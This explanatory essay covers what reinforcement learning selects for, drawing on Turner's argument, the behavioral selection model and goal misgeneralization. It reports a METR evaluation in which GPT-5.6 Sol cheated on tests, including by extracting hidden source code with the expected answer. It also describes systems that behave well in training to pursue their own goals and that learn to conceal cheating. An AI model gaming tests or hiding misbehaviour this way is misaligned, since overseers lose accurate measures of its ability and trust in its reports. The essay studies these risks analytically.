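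*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) compares in-context learning to plasticity, an animal's ability to adjust during its life, and compares learning stored in the parameters to evolution. Biologists expect plasticity to be useful when conditions change between generations but an animal can find reliable cues during its life. The paper reports that this principle accurately predicted which kind of learning would dominate in its networks.

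Other work applies the idea to the effort a trained model spends on a problem. In *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), models gradually moved from working through combinations to eliminating possibilities as the problems became more complex, although their training had not explicitly penalized effort. The shift was weak or absent on two types of problem where elimination saves little work. The paper interprets this pattern as a rational use of limited resources. However, a gradual shift in the predicted direction is a modest test of the idea, and a model might have learned the same habits from human examples of problem solving.

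### What training selects for

A system can score well on its objective without having the objective as its goal. Selection favours birds that leave more offspring, but a bird sitting on an oversized fake egg is following a rule about eggs rather than pursuing offspring. In July 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning works similarly, because reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to the reward.

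Turner called a system a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without getting reward. He denied that training would normally produce such a system. In 2023 he specified that his claim was about algorithms such as PPO, which directly adjust the probability of each action without a model of the environment.

The arithmetic of such an algorithm shows how a system can miss a high reward. Suppose that it exploits a bug in the scoring with probability *p*, earning *R*₁, and otherwise does the task honestly, earning *R*₂. Its average reward is *pR*₁ + (1 − *p*)*R*₂. If a single parameter θ sets the log odds of exploiting the bug, the average reward changes with θ at a rate of

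p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂)

When *p* is 0.001, this is about 1/250 of its value when *p* is 0.5. The algorithm therefore hardly reinforces an exploit that the system rarely tries, however much reward it earns, much as selection can't spread a mutation that hasn't occurred. The reinforcement grows if the system starts to use the exploit more often.

*When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports an objection to Turner's claim from the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For instance, an algorithm that plans by predicting future rewards comes much closer to pursuing reward than one that only repeats what worked.

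In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a principle that covers both positions. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, we should expect a system to have whatever patterns of thought make it behave in ways that lead training to preserve those patterns. A desire for reward could do this, but so could a desire to complete tasks, or an unrelated long-term goal that the system can best achieve by behaving well during training. The table gives a simple example.

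| What the system pursues | Scoring works properly | Scoring has a bug | No scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing tasks | Completes the task | Completes the task | Completes the task |
| High scores | Completes the task | Exploits the bug | Unclear |
| A long-term goal of its own | Completes the task | Does whatever training favours | Pursues its goal |

Behaviour under proper scoring can't distinguish the three. Faulty scoring is more informative, and a recent evaluation supplies an example.

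#### Cheating on an evaluation

In June 2026 METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

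| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measure of the model's ability. They vary more than twentyfold depending on whether "success" means passing the test or doing the work, because the model often passed without doing the work.

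One would expect this cheating if training had rewarded passing tests by any available means. It doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because METR didn't offer it a choice between reward without the task and the task without reward. A learned habit of making tests pass would produce the same cheating. METR also says that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Its post doesn't establish which behaviour earned reward during training.

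METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because OpenAI had been able to detect and report it. METR might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. Training that penalizes only detected cheating favours honesty and successful concealment equally.

### Familiar and new situations

Both foraging studies tested their agents at distances within the range used in training. Agents that behave almost identically within that range can behave very differently outside it. For example, an agent might train on the patches in Wispinski's experiment with journeys of 40 to 80 steps, and learn to increase its time in each patch linearly with journey length.

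| Journey (steps) | Best stay without discounting | Stay under the straight-line rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 78 | 78 |
| 60 | 93 | 91 |
| 80 | 105 | 105 |
| 400 | 194 | about 320 |

The rule loses almost no reward within the training range, so training would hardly change it. On a 400-step journey, it makes the agent stay about 65% too long and lose 7% of its reward. Someone who knew only the objective and the agent's training record could not have predicted this error.

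The loss is small here because the agent is still collecting food, but a difference in goals could matter much more. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the Redwood essay, stresses that systems that behave almost identically in training can lead to radically different outcomes once deployed, depending on what motivates them. It still describes the selection model as useful for prediction, especially in the short to medium term, but acknowledges that the model leaves out how a system's motivations might change as it reflects on them.

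A reader of the original essay raised the further problem that some systems may keep learning after release. Selection would then continue in the new situations, so a prediction would have to specify when in the system's use it applied.
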